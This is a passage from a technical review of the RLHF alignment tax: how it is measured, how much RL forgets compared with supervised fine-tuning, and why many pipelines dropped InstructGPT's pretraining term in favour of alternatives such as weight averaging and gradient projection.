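*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, October 2026) surveys the code history of seven open frameworks, including OpenRLHF, verl and Hugging Face's TRL, and catalogs 65 training methods that they contain or once contained. PPO is in six of the seven frameworks, but the catalog has no entry for PPO-ptx.

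The catalog goes back to PPO's publication in 2017, so the option's age doesn't explain its absence. Some framework may still have it, because Pan looked mainly where each framework defines its algorithms, and a setting for an extra dataset could be elsewhere in the code. For similar reasons, he treats his count of included methods as a lower bound.

The catalog contains two likelihood losses that resemble the pretraining term. In June 2026, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL added VAPO, a method that includes a log-likelihood loss on positive examples. In September 2026, verl added ECHO, an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict observations, the text its environment returns when it acts. Neither is replay in InstructGPT's sense, because the extra training signal comes from the new task rather than an older corpus.

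Default settings have also moved away from the KL penalty. According to Pan, TRL now sets the KL coefficient to zero unless the user changes it, so an ordinary run lacks the protection that Qwen's team had found sufficient for most benchmarks.

Pan also compared methods that were included in a framework with a sample of those that were not. Changes to a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss made up 29 percent of the included methods and 9 percent of the others. Frameworks typically expose the most widely included methods as one or two settings. The pretraining term resembles these changes in having a single coefficient, γ, but its code also needs a second stream of data, with its own batch size, sequence length and loss.

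## How the alignment tax is measured and how much RL forgets

The alignment tax on a benchmark is one score minus another:

$$\text{tax} = \text{score before training} - \text{score after training}$$

A positive result means that performance fell. Both scores depend on how researchers run the test as well as on the model's ability, which accounts for some of the disagreement about whether reinforcement learning (RL) damages language models.

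### Baseline, prompt and answer format

The score before training can come from the pretrained model or from one that has already had supervised fine-tuning. For the largest InstructGPT model trained with plain PPO, the few-shot SQuADv2 tax is 17.8 points measured from GPT-3 and 14.0 measured from the fine-tuned model. Only the first figure includes any damage that supervised fine-tuning did.

The measured alignment tax also depends on the prompt. A zero-shot test underestimates a pretrained model's ability, since the model may not answer a question at all without examples, and this makes later training look better than it is. Adding worked examples to the prompt raises the pretrained model's score and therefore the measured tax.

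Prompts can also distort the score after training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code. The model seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt had no examples, but much less when the prompt included a few. Without examples, it might answer a question about US presidents with code that contained the answer, which was hard for the scoring program to extract.

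Answer format causes similar errors. When the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, some models trained to reason about code answered with the number instead of the option's letter. A program that looks for a letter marks this as wrong, even though the number may be correct.

### Counting lost and gained questions

Averages hide losses that gains offset. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after training:

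| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 20 |

If a model answers 70 benchmark questions correctly both before and after RL, its alignment tax is zero, even if it now fails 10 of the original 70 and answers 10 others correctly. The tax is F − B, where F is the share of questions lost and B is the share gained, so it is zero whenever F equals B, however large they are.

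Harmon and colleagues count F and B separately. They argue that facts are not interchangeable, so recalling one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also correct for lucky guesses, since most of their tests are multiple-choice. With k options, and accuracies a before training and a′ after it, the corrected figure is

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\Big(F - \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a'),\ 0\Big)$$

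The formula assumes that each answer reflects either knowledge or a random guess. With four options, random guesses are wrong three times as often as they are right, so the 30 wrong answers in the example imply 10 lucky guesses. Only 60 of the 70 correct answers therefore reflect knowledge. After training, the model gets 30 percent of all questions wrong, so about 3 of the 10 lucky guesses should become wrong by chance. Subtracting those leaves 7 questions really lost, and the same reasoning gives 7 really gained.

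Real models don't guess evenly, and the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently the second time. The correction removes only part of this noise.

The study covers nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks, and compares each model with the checkpoint it was trained from. The table gives corrected percentages for some of these combinations. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a variant of PPO that has no value model. It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

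| Trained model | Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, with RL | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised, on another model's reasoning | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, with GRPO | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | Supervised, on mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |
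| INTELLECT-2 32B | Further RL on a trained model | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Llama comes close to the invented example. Its overall score barely moved, but it lost about one question in nine. The losses and gains were in different places. In mathematics it lost 7.3 percent and gained 19.3, while in the category called culture it lost 25.3 and gained 3.9. (That category contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films.)

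INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of how large the noise is. The researchers suspect that training hardly changed the model, so most of the 1.3 percent may be random. The noise is probably larger for weaker models, which are unsure more often.

Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting in widely used pipelines is mostly low to moderate, well below what earlier continual learning research had led them to expect. They analyzed RL and supervised fine-tuning together because the two behaved similarly. For example, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B come from the same pretrained model, and their numbers nearly match.

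Some of the apparent gains and losses reflect changes in how well a model uses its knowledge rather than in what it knows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the pretrained models answered directly while the trained ones first wrote out their reasoning, which probably inflates the gains in mathematics. Much of the 21.4 percent loss in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred because the model ignored the prompt, and it sometimes produced random text in several languages. A user would still notice such a loss, but it may need a different remedy than a forgotten fact would.

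### Anthropic's assistant and GPT-4

Two early comparisons found little or no tax in large models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters using PPO with a learned reward model, a very weak KL penalty and no pretraining term.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports average accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models got worse after RLHF. Zero-shot scores improved for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, and their few-shot scores stayed the same. The paper calls the improvement an "alignment bonus" and warns that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions.

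The unchanged few-shot scores suggest that the bonus came mainly from better use of existing knowledge. A coding test also suggests this. RLHF raised the 52-billion-parameter code model's score, but adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

Size may not fully explain the difference between small and large models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic listed the answer options in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They also collected human feedback on replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better.

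InstructGPT showed the opposite trend, with the largest model losing more on SQuADv2 than the smallest. On HellaSwag, which both projects used, plain PPO lowered the largest InstructGPT model's zero-shot score by almost 4 points, while Anthropic's training raised the scores of its larger models. Format could again be the reason. InstructGPT's test compared the probabilities of four continuations, and RLHF might make a model better at choosing from a list but worse at assigning probabilities to ordinary stories.

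The starting models also differed. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations. Anthropic had trained its models to imitate, without a prompt, the predictions that a 52-billion-parameter model made when its prompt showed a helpful assistant at work. This step came before RL and used a KL loss, and half of its text came from the pretraining data.

A year later, OpenAI published its own comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before RLHF and 74.0 percent after. The prompts contained worked explanations, which suit a pretrained model. OpenAI concluded that RLHF did not substantially change the model's capability.

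The average again doesn't show the changes on individual exams, where scores fell on 15 and rose on 13. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent. These exams are short, so the changes amount to 4 fewer right answers out of 30 in Microeconomics and 8 more out of 60 in Chemistry.

The average also gives a 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as a 1,080-question medical exam, on which GPT-4's score fell from 77.9 to 74.7 percent after RL. Pooling the roughly 3,340 questions turns the gain of 0.3 points into a loss of 0.2, so the tax is close to zero either way. But GPT-4 gave 68 fewer right answers on the exams where its score fell and 61 more on the others, so it must have missed at least 68 questions after RL that it had answered correctly before. The true number is probably higher, because gains and losses within each exam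 also cancel.

OpenAI did not disclose how it trained GPT-4, so outsiders don't know whether a pretraining term contributed to this result. The comparison also leaves out written answers, where InstructGPT's scores had dropped most. OpenAI explained that its way of sampling written answers probably favored models that follow instructions.

### RL against supervised fine-tuning

In 2025, two research groups compared how much a model forgets when it learns the same new task through RL or through supervised fine-tuning. Both found that RL caused much less forgetting.

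In *RL's Razor*, MIT researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For mathematics, the supervised runs used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The researchers measured forgetting on six other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and a Python coding test.

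A method can appear to forget less because it has learned less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old scores. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores stayed nearly unchanged with RL but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

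*Retaining by Doing*, from Princeton, covers Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, MMLU, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. For supervised fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers and the researchers kept the correct ones. The loss in the table is the average drop on the other tasks, which also included a mathematics test and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

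| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of the drops in score after supervised fine-tuning look more like a change in how the model replies than a loss of knowledge. On AlpacaEval, a chat test that reports how often a judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B started at 41.6 percent. It scored 0.0 after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown and 42.0 after RL on the same puzzles. Even a model with no knowledge of a topic can win an occasional comparison, so a score of zero suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped writing normal replies.

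Lower learning rates reduced forgetting in the supervised runs, but the models did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learned to answer science questions. RL preserved more of the model's original circuits, the groups of attention heads the model relied on for earlier tasks, but learned the new task more slowly.

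### On-policy data or a small KL divergence

RL trains on answers the current model has just written, known as on-policy data, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. Both the MIT and the Princeton researchers found that this difference explains most of the gap.

The Princeton group trained without the KL penalty and ruled it out as the reason RL forgets little. GRPO had similar gains and losses with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. The researchers also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each response with others sampled for the same prompt. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little in most cases.

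A model can still forget other tasks when trained on its own answers if they were all written before training began. After Llama 3.2 1B was trained this way on its own correct MMLU answers, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. Having the model write new answers at the start of each epoch largely fixed the problem and took less computation than sampling at every step.

The MIT experiments tested the effects of on-policy data and of learning from mistakes separately. Training with a version of REINFORCE that used only the current model's correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on fixed examples of both right and wrong answers caused as much as supervised fine-tuning.

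The groups disagree about why on-policy data helps. *RL's Razor* attributes it to distance, on the grounds that many different models can solve a new task equally well and on-policy training finds one close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in wording A with probability 0.4, correctly in wording B with probability 0.1, and wrongly the rest of the time. In the paper's idealized analysis, RL scales up both correct wordings in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher who always uses wording B ends at 0 and 1. Both models are then always right, but the KL divergences from the original are

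$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30$$

A real network will not follow this path exactly, since the proof assumes a simpler family of models.

The MIT group tested whether the distance predicts forgetting by training a small image network on clothing and digits, then training it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Across hundreds of runs, the forward KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting on clothing. Reverse KL explained 93 percent, and the size of the weight changes explained at most 58 percent. For the language models, forward KL explained 71 percent.

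The strongest evidence for the distance explanation is a supervised run that forgot less than the RL runs did. It used labels calculated to make the image network fully accurate with the smallest possible KL divergence. So on-policy sampling may be just a convenient way to find a solution close to the starting model.

The Princeton group found a weaker relationship in its own experiments. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27 percent of the variance. For Llama 3.2 1B, RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning on IFEval produced a smaller divergence, 61.1, but a loss of 26.2 points. Comparing divergences across tasks may be unfair, since they depend on the length and type of the answers. But the rule also failed within a single task, MMLU, where training the same model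 on its own earlier answers produced a smaller divergence but more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers.

### How this fits with InstructGPT's losses

InstructGPT's PPO also trained on replies the model had just written, and its largest model still lost 18 points on SQuADv2, so on-policy data is not enough to prevent forgetting. This does not contradict the finding that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, because Ouyang and colleagues never compared the two at equal performance on a new task. But the 2025 experiments also found almost no loss in absolute terms, and this difference from InstructGPT needs an explanation.

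The type of reward is probably part of why some RL runs forget more than others. When every answer in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has no further effect on the model. A learned reward model can nearly always give a higher score to a reply that is longer, politer or better organized, so training on each prompt keeps changing the model. Two other projects without right-or-wrong rewards also saw losses. The PPO-max models got worse at a Chinese exam, and Qwen3 models lost mathematical skill during RL on general chat. Anthropic's larger models are a counterexample, since they were also trained with a learned reward model but did not show such losses.

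The baselines also differ. InstructGPT measured losses relative to GPT-3, while both 2025 studies measured them relative to the instruction-tuned models they started from. The 2025 results therefore exclude anything those models had already lost since pretraining.

InstructGPT's worst losses were also on tests where a change in wording can lower the score, such as SQuADv2 and translation. The 2025 studies relied mostly on multiple-choice questions and automatic checks of correctness. Wording can't explain all of InstructGPT's losses, because plain PPO also lowered its score on the Winograd pronoun test.

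Training length and model age explain less. The Princeton runs used about 100,000 to 130,000 replies, roughly half of InstructGPT's 256,000. Newer models were trained on far more text per parameter than GPT-3, which should make forgetting worse if Marek and colleagues' results on supervised fine-tuning carry over to RL.

No published experiment in this group changes these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would train a current model with PPO against a learned reward model, then test it on both SQuADv2 and multiple-choice exams, with and without worked examples.

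RL with right-or-wrong rewards can also weaken a model's existing abilities. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points on other tasks after REINFORCE training on IFEval. In a simulation with simple probability curves, the Princeton group found that RL began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the starting model would produce.

The small losses in the 2025 studies are averages over whole benchmarks, so they could hide questions that the model answered correctly before RL but not after, as GPT-4's exam average did. Shen and colleagues looked at the results behind such an average and found that long RL runs overwrote abilities the model had acquired, even though the set of training prompts never changed.

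## Why many pipelines dropped the pretraining term

Many published RLHF recipes have no pretraining term, and their developers rarely explain why. Most of the reasons in print come from researchers proposing a replacement.

### Published objectives without the term

Anthropic had already trained its 2022 assistant without a pretraining term. Two open studies of PPO from 2024 also present objectives with only a reward and a KL penalty. In one, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models starting from Tülu 2, an open chat model based on Meta's Llama 2. In the other, Hugging Face and its partners reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. That reproduction provides little evidence about PPO-ptx, because OpenAI didn't introduce the pretraining term until 2022.

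*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, gives an objective that differs from standard PPO. The model writes K replies to each problem x, and the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i}\Big(\text{Clip}(\rho_{j,i})\,\big(r(x,y_j)-\bar r(x)\big)-\tau\,(\log\rho_{j,i})^2\Big)\Big]$$

r̄ is the average reward of the K replies, N is the number of tokens in the batch, and τ sets the strength of the squared penalty. The ratio ρ is the same as in PPO. The clip removes the gradient for tokens whose ratio has moved too far in either direction, and the squared penalty discourages smaller moves. Both compare the model with the recent version of itself that generated the replies. The formula contains neither a frozen reference model nor a corpus, so nothing in it pulls the model back toward its starting point.

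A published formula can leave out parts of the actual training. For example, InstructGPT's published objective omits PPO's clipping. Moonshot used an auxiliary likelihood loss during RL for Kimi K2, and may have kept it for the successor, Kimi K2.5, without including it in that model's formula.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026. He presents InstructGPT's pretraining gradients among other tools that some prominent models have used. He writes that many such tools appear in one model and disappear in the next because developers use them to stabilize an experimental setup that they can later simplify. This is the closest thing to a general explanation from someone who trains such models, but Lambert, who also co-wrote the Ivison study, doesn't apply it specifically to the pretraining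 term.

### Compute and access to the data

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) objects that replaying pretraining text takes extra computation and programming, and that most models' pretraining data is not public. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that replay brings more settings to tune. Neither paper explains a decision to remove the term from a working pipeline.

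Mixing in extra data lengthens training. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on safety data took 1 hour 49 minutes, and adding general data raised that to 4 hours 5 minutes. InstructGPT's pretraining term doubled the PPO training time. Even without the term, PPO needs a lot of memory because, as Hugging Face notes, it typically keeps three or four models loaded.

But the pretraining term should add proportionally less compute when the model writes long chains of reasoning. Kimi K2.5's answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, average about 25,000 tokens. InstructGPT's eight pretraining passages per episode would add about 16,000 tokens, and a model processes existing text much faster than it writes new text. Compute is therefore a better explanation for why small academic projects dropped the term than for why a lab that already generates such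 long answers did.

Lack of data also explains only some cases. Ivison and colleagues started from a model whose pretraining data Meta had not released, so they could not have used PPO-ptx in its original form. But Moonshot pretrained its own model on about 15 trillion tokens of text and then about 15 trillion more of mixed images and text, so it could have replayed as much of this data as it wanted.

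### Lost reward and a smaller tax

A team that judges its models by reward or human preference has a reason to drop a term that lowers the reward. Lin and colleagues found that every method they tried for reducing the alignment tax also reduced the reward. Still, this is a better reason to use a small coefficient than to drop the term. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba warned that too large a coefficient hinders alignment, but they kept the term. In the InstructGPT experiments, labelers' ratings barely changed as the coefficient γ rose.

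A more convincing reason is that many developers saw little damage to repair. Wang and colleagues describe Anthropic's results as a challenge to the idea of an alignment tax, since its larger models mostly improved without pretraining gradients. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with five different preference datasets and compared the results with the supervised model:

| Tests | Before PPO | After PPO, worst dataset | After PPO, best dataset |
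|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 54.9 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 47.8 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 79.4 | 92.8 |

The largest drop in knowledge, reasoning or coding was half a point. The drop in safety came from training on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Ivison and colleagues suggest that its volunteers tend to prefer more toxic replies. Mixing in web text would be unlikely to fix that.

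Moonshot tested whether RL on images made its model worse at text. Scores on three text benchmarks rose by about 2 points each, with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, going from 84.7 to 86.4 percent. A team with these results has little reason to add a loss that protects text ability.

However, these teams did not repeat InstructGPT's hardest tests. Lin and colleagues did, using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. As the reward rose during training, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. Part of the apparent improvement since 2022 may therefore come from developers no longer measuring the abilities that declined most.

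Broader RL training could also have made the term less necessary. InstructGPT's reward came entirely from a model of labelers' preferences, while Kimi K2.5's RL covers knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, with automatic checks where an answer is verifiable. Rewarding coding tasks protects coding ability more directly than training on random pages of code would. No developer cites this as a reason for omitting the term, but it fits the evidence that RL with right-or-wrong rewards causes little forgetting. Broader RL offers less protection to abilities outside its training tasks, such as translation if it is left out.

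### From PPO to direct preference optimization

Many teams stopped using PPO altogether. Lin and colleagues wrote that nearly all the latest open models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard came from one of two simpler methods. In rejection sampling, the model writes several replies to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies that people or another model have already ranked. Its loss for a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l is

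$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability compared with the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model, no value model and no new replies during training, which makes it cheaper and simpler than PPO.

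A pretraining term would undo much of that saving. With InstructGPT's maximum lengths, a pair of replies and their prompts would contain at most 4,000 tokens. Eight pretraining passages would add 16,000, so the model would train on about five times as many tokens.

Still, models trained with DPO also need protection against forgetting. In a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, DPO lowered coding scores on three of the five datasets, by as much as 6 points, while PPO didn't lower them on any. This fits the finding that training on the current model's own replies, as PPO does, causes less forgetting. Teams that switched to DPO to save compute may have lost more of their models' existing abilities than they would have with PPO.

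Some DPO recipes do contain a likelihood term, including the one for Meta's Llama 3, but it has a different purpose. Lambert gives a version that, in simplified notation, adds a supervised loss on the preferred reply:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |y_w| is the preferred reply's length in tokens and λ is the mixing coefficient. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. The added term penalizes a drop in the preferred reply's probability. Suppose both replies start with a log-probability of −100, and training moves the preferred one to −110 and the rejected one to −150. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the preferred reply has become about 22,000 times less likely.

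Unlike InstructGPT's pretraining term, this one trains on replies from the new preference data so that the model learns to write them. Any protection it gives to reading comprehension or translation is incidental.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

The best-tested substitute for the pretraining term requires no extra loss at all. Lin and colleagues take the model's weights before RLHF, θ₀, and its weights afterwards, θ, and combine them:

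$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Setting α = 0 gives the model before RLHF, α = 1 gives the model after it, and values in between interpolate linearly between the two models' weights. For example, if a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.55.

A simple calculation shows why stopping partway can be a good bargain. Suppose that the reward peaks at the RLHF model, that the benchmark score peaks at the original one, and that both follow a parabola along the line. The averaged model then keeps 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain in reward and α² of the benchmark loss:

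| α | Reward gain kept | Benchmark loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

As PPO moves the model away from its starting point, most of the reward gain comes early and most of the damage comes late. Real networks follow this pattern only roughly, and a model whose reward was still climbing when training stopped would have to give up more reward to avoid the same damage.

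Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier to offer another explanation for why averaging models helps. Two models can solve the same task by relying on different features, such as an animal's shape and its texture, and each feature sometimes fails. Averaging the models lets the result draw on both sets of features. In their formula, if each model uses n features and none overlap, averaging helps as much as doubling n. It doesn't help if all the features overlap or if the two tasks have nothing in common.

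Researchers tested the hypothesis that ordinary language tasks and RLHF have more in common in a network's early layers, which handle basic properties of words. They split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time with its pre-RLHF weights, leaving the other two as RLHF had made them. Averaging the earliest block improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The pattern also appeared in models trained with PPO and DPO. A theory about a one-layer classifier can't establish why this happens in a language model, but the result suggests that using the same averaging ratio, α, for every layer gives up some performance.

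The refined method, heterogeneous model averaging, therefore gives each of the three blocks its own α while holding the average of the three α values fixed. It sets these values to maximize the likelihood of about 2,000 high-reward replies from the RLHF model. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, reading comprehension scores from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation scores from 36.6 to 37.2. Using six or nine blocks worked slightly worse, probably because the additional α values led to overfitting.

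Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this discards four fifths of what RLHF changed, so it is surprising that the reward survives. The parabolas above would keep only 36 percent of it. The expected figure would be 96 percent if α were the weight on the original model, but their formulas consistently make it the weight on the RLHF model. Anyone using the method should try several values, which is easy because averaging needs no further training, whereas testing another γ in PPO-ptx takes a new run.

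The model before RLHF has already had supervised fine-tuning, so averaging back toward it can't restore abilities that fine-tuning damaged, though training on pretraining text might.

### Averaging against replay and KL penalties

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA partly because its pretraining corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens is public, so they could compare averaging with replay of the original data. They had 400 million tokens of RLHF data and added between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text (100 million to 1.6 billion tokens). They adjusted the strength of replay by changing this amount, with no separate coefficient.

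Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. The paper presents these results only as curves of reward against benchmark score, so it gives no exact margins.

The comparison used rejection sampling, not PPO-ptx, with 32 replies to each prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the starting model on the best replies together with the pretraining text, so both losses were ordinary supervised losses.

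Replay also used fewer pretraining tokens per reply token than InstructGPT did. InstructGPT used roughly 16, assuming all passages and replies were full length, while the highest ratio here was 4. Alibaba's team had found that the pretraining data needed to be much larger than the PPO data, so using more of it might have changed the result.

Lin and colleagues blame replay's losses on low coverage, since the sample was a tiny part of the corpus. They give its share as about 0.03 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, but 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion is 0.13 percent. The share itself should matter little, because a large random sample represents common kinds of text well, just as a poll of a few thousand people can describe a whole country. Coverage is a more plausible problem for rare skills. If one token in a million came from French text with an English translation,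 the largest sample would contain only about 1,600 such tokens.

They did use PPO to compare averaging with the KL penalty. They trained models with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged a PPO model with its starting point. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved more benchmark performance at the same reward. They could not fairly test coefficients below 0.05, because the models collapsed before reaching their highest reward, refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence.

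Under PPO, averaging beat a stronger KL penalty, as PPO-ptx had in the InstructGPT experiments. No PPO run included both averaging and PPO-ptx. A team could use both by training with the pretraining term and then averaging the resulting model with the starting model.

### Merging in later safety training

In 2026, Sun and colleagues tested weight averaging, which they call merging, as one of several baselines. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to handle harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both in turn, but not PPO. The table shows the DPO results for Llama. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, and higher scores are better throughout.

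| Method | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| DPO, then merging | 73.2 | 30.8 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| DPO with general data | 57.3 | 15.4 | 64.5 | 71.4 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.9 | 38.4 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

Merging recovered 85 percent of the performance lost on IFEval but kept about half of the safety gains. The parabolas predict this kind of tradeoff when α is small, and it may be a bad one for a safety team.

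Adding 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback, a set of ranked chat replies, to 10,000 safety examples recovered slightly more IFEval performance but erased nearly all the safety gains. Unlike pretraining passages, the UltraFeedback examples trained the model to answer requests, which may have competed directly with learning to refuse some of them.

Merging methods tuned on a benchmark can also fail to protect abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. Lin and colleagues tried AdaMerging, which learns a separate ratio for each layer from examples of a task. When they used reading-comprehension data, it did little for common sense. Protecting all of a language model's abilities this way would require examples of each one, and some, such as learning from examples in a prompt, have no obvious dataset.

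### Gradient projection

The last row of the table is Sun and colleagues' own method. Instead of adding a gradient from old text, gradient projection removes the part of the new gradient that would affect old abilities:

1. Take a small set of examples for each ability to protect. The researchers used about 200 each for helpfulness and truthfulness.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set.
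3. From these gradients, build a matrix U whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
4. Replace each safety gradient g with g − UUᵀg, and update the model with the result.
5. Recompute the reference gradients every few steps, since they change as the model does.

If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the reference gradient points along the first axis, the projected gradient is (0, 4). A small enough step along it leaves the reference loss unchanged. The projection also turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4), so it discards changes that would have improved the old ability along with those that would have harmed it.

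Sun and colleagues prove that, to first order, this is the steepest direction for improving safety without changing the reference losses. Ignoring curvature matters most for skills the model has already learned well, because near the minimum of a loss the gradient is almost zero and barely indicates which directions would increase the loss. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step, so it may no longer be at right angles to the reference gradients.

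The examples also protect only the abilities they cover. After DPO on helpfulness data alone, Qwen scored 1.9 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, down from 3.3 percent before training. With truthfulness data alone, it scored 3.2 percent, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell.

The method's headline improvement is less impressive than it looks. When Llama had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, projection raised the average gain over the original model from 19.7 to 33.0 percent. This figure averages percentage changes on ten tests, so a small absolute change on a very low score counts heavily. The original model scored only 1.90 percent on SimpleQA, so a rise from 0.28 to 3.28 percent on that test adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole 13.3-point improvement. The individual scores are better evidence. After supervised fine-tuning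 of Llama, projection kept over 90 percent of the gains on StrongReject and WildChat but recovered only 31 percent of the loss on IFEval.

In one experiment, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for training with general data, and used about a sixth as many tokens. Projection could in principle work with PPO, since it only needs a gradient to modify. But PPO's gradients are noisier than those of supervised training, and nobody has yet shown that projection has the same benefit with PPO.

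### Selecting preference data

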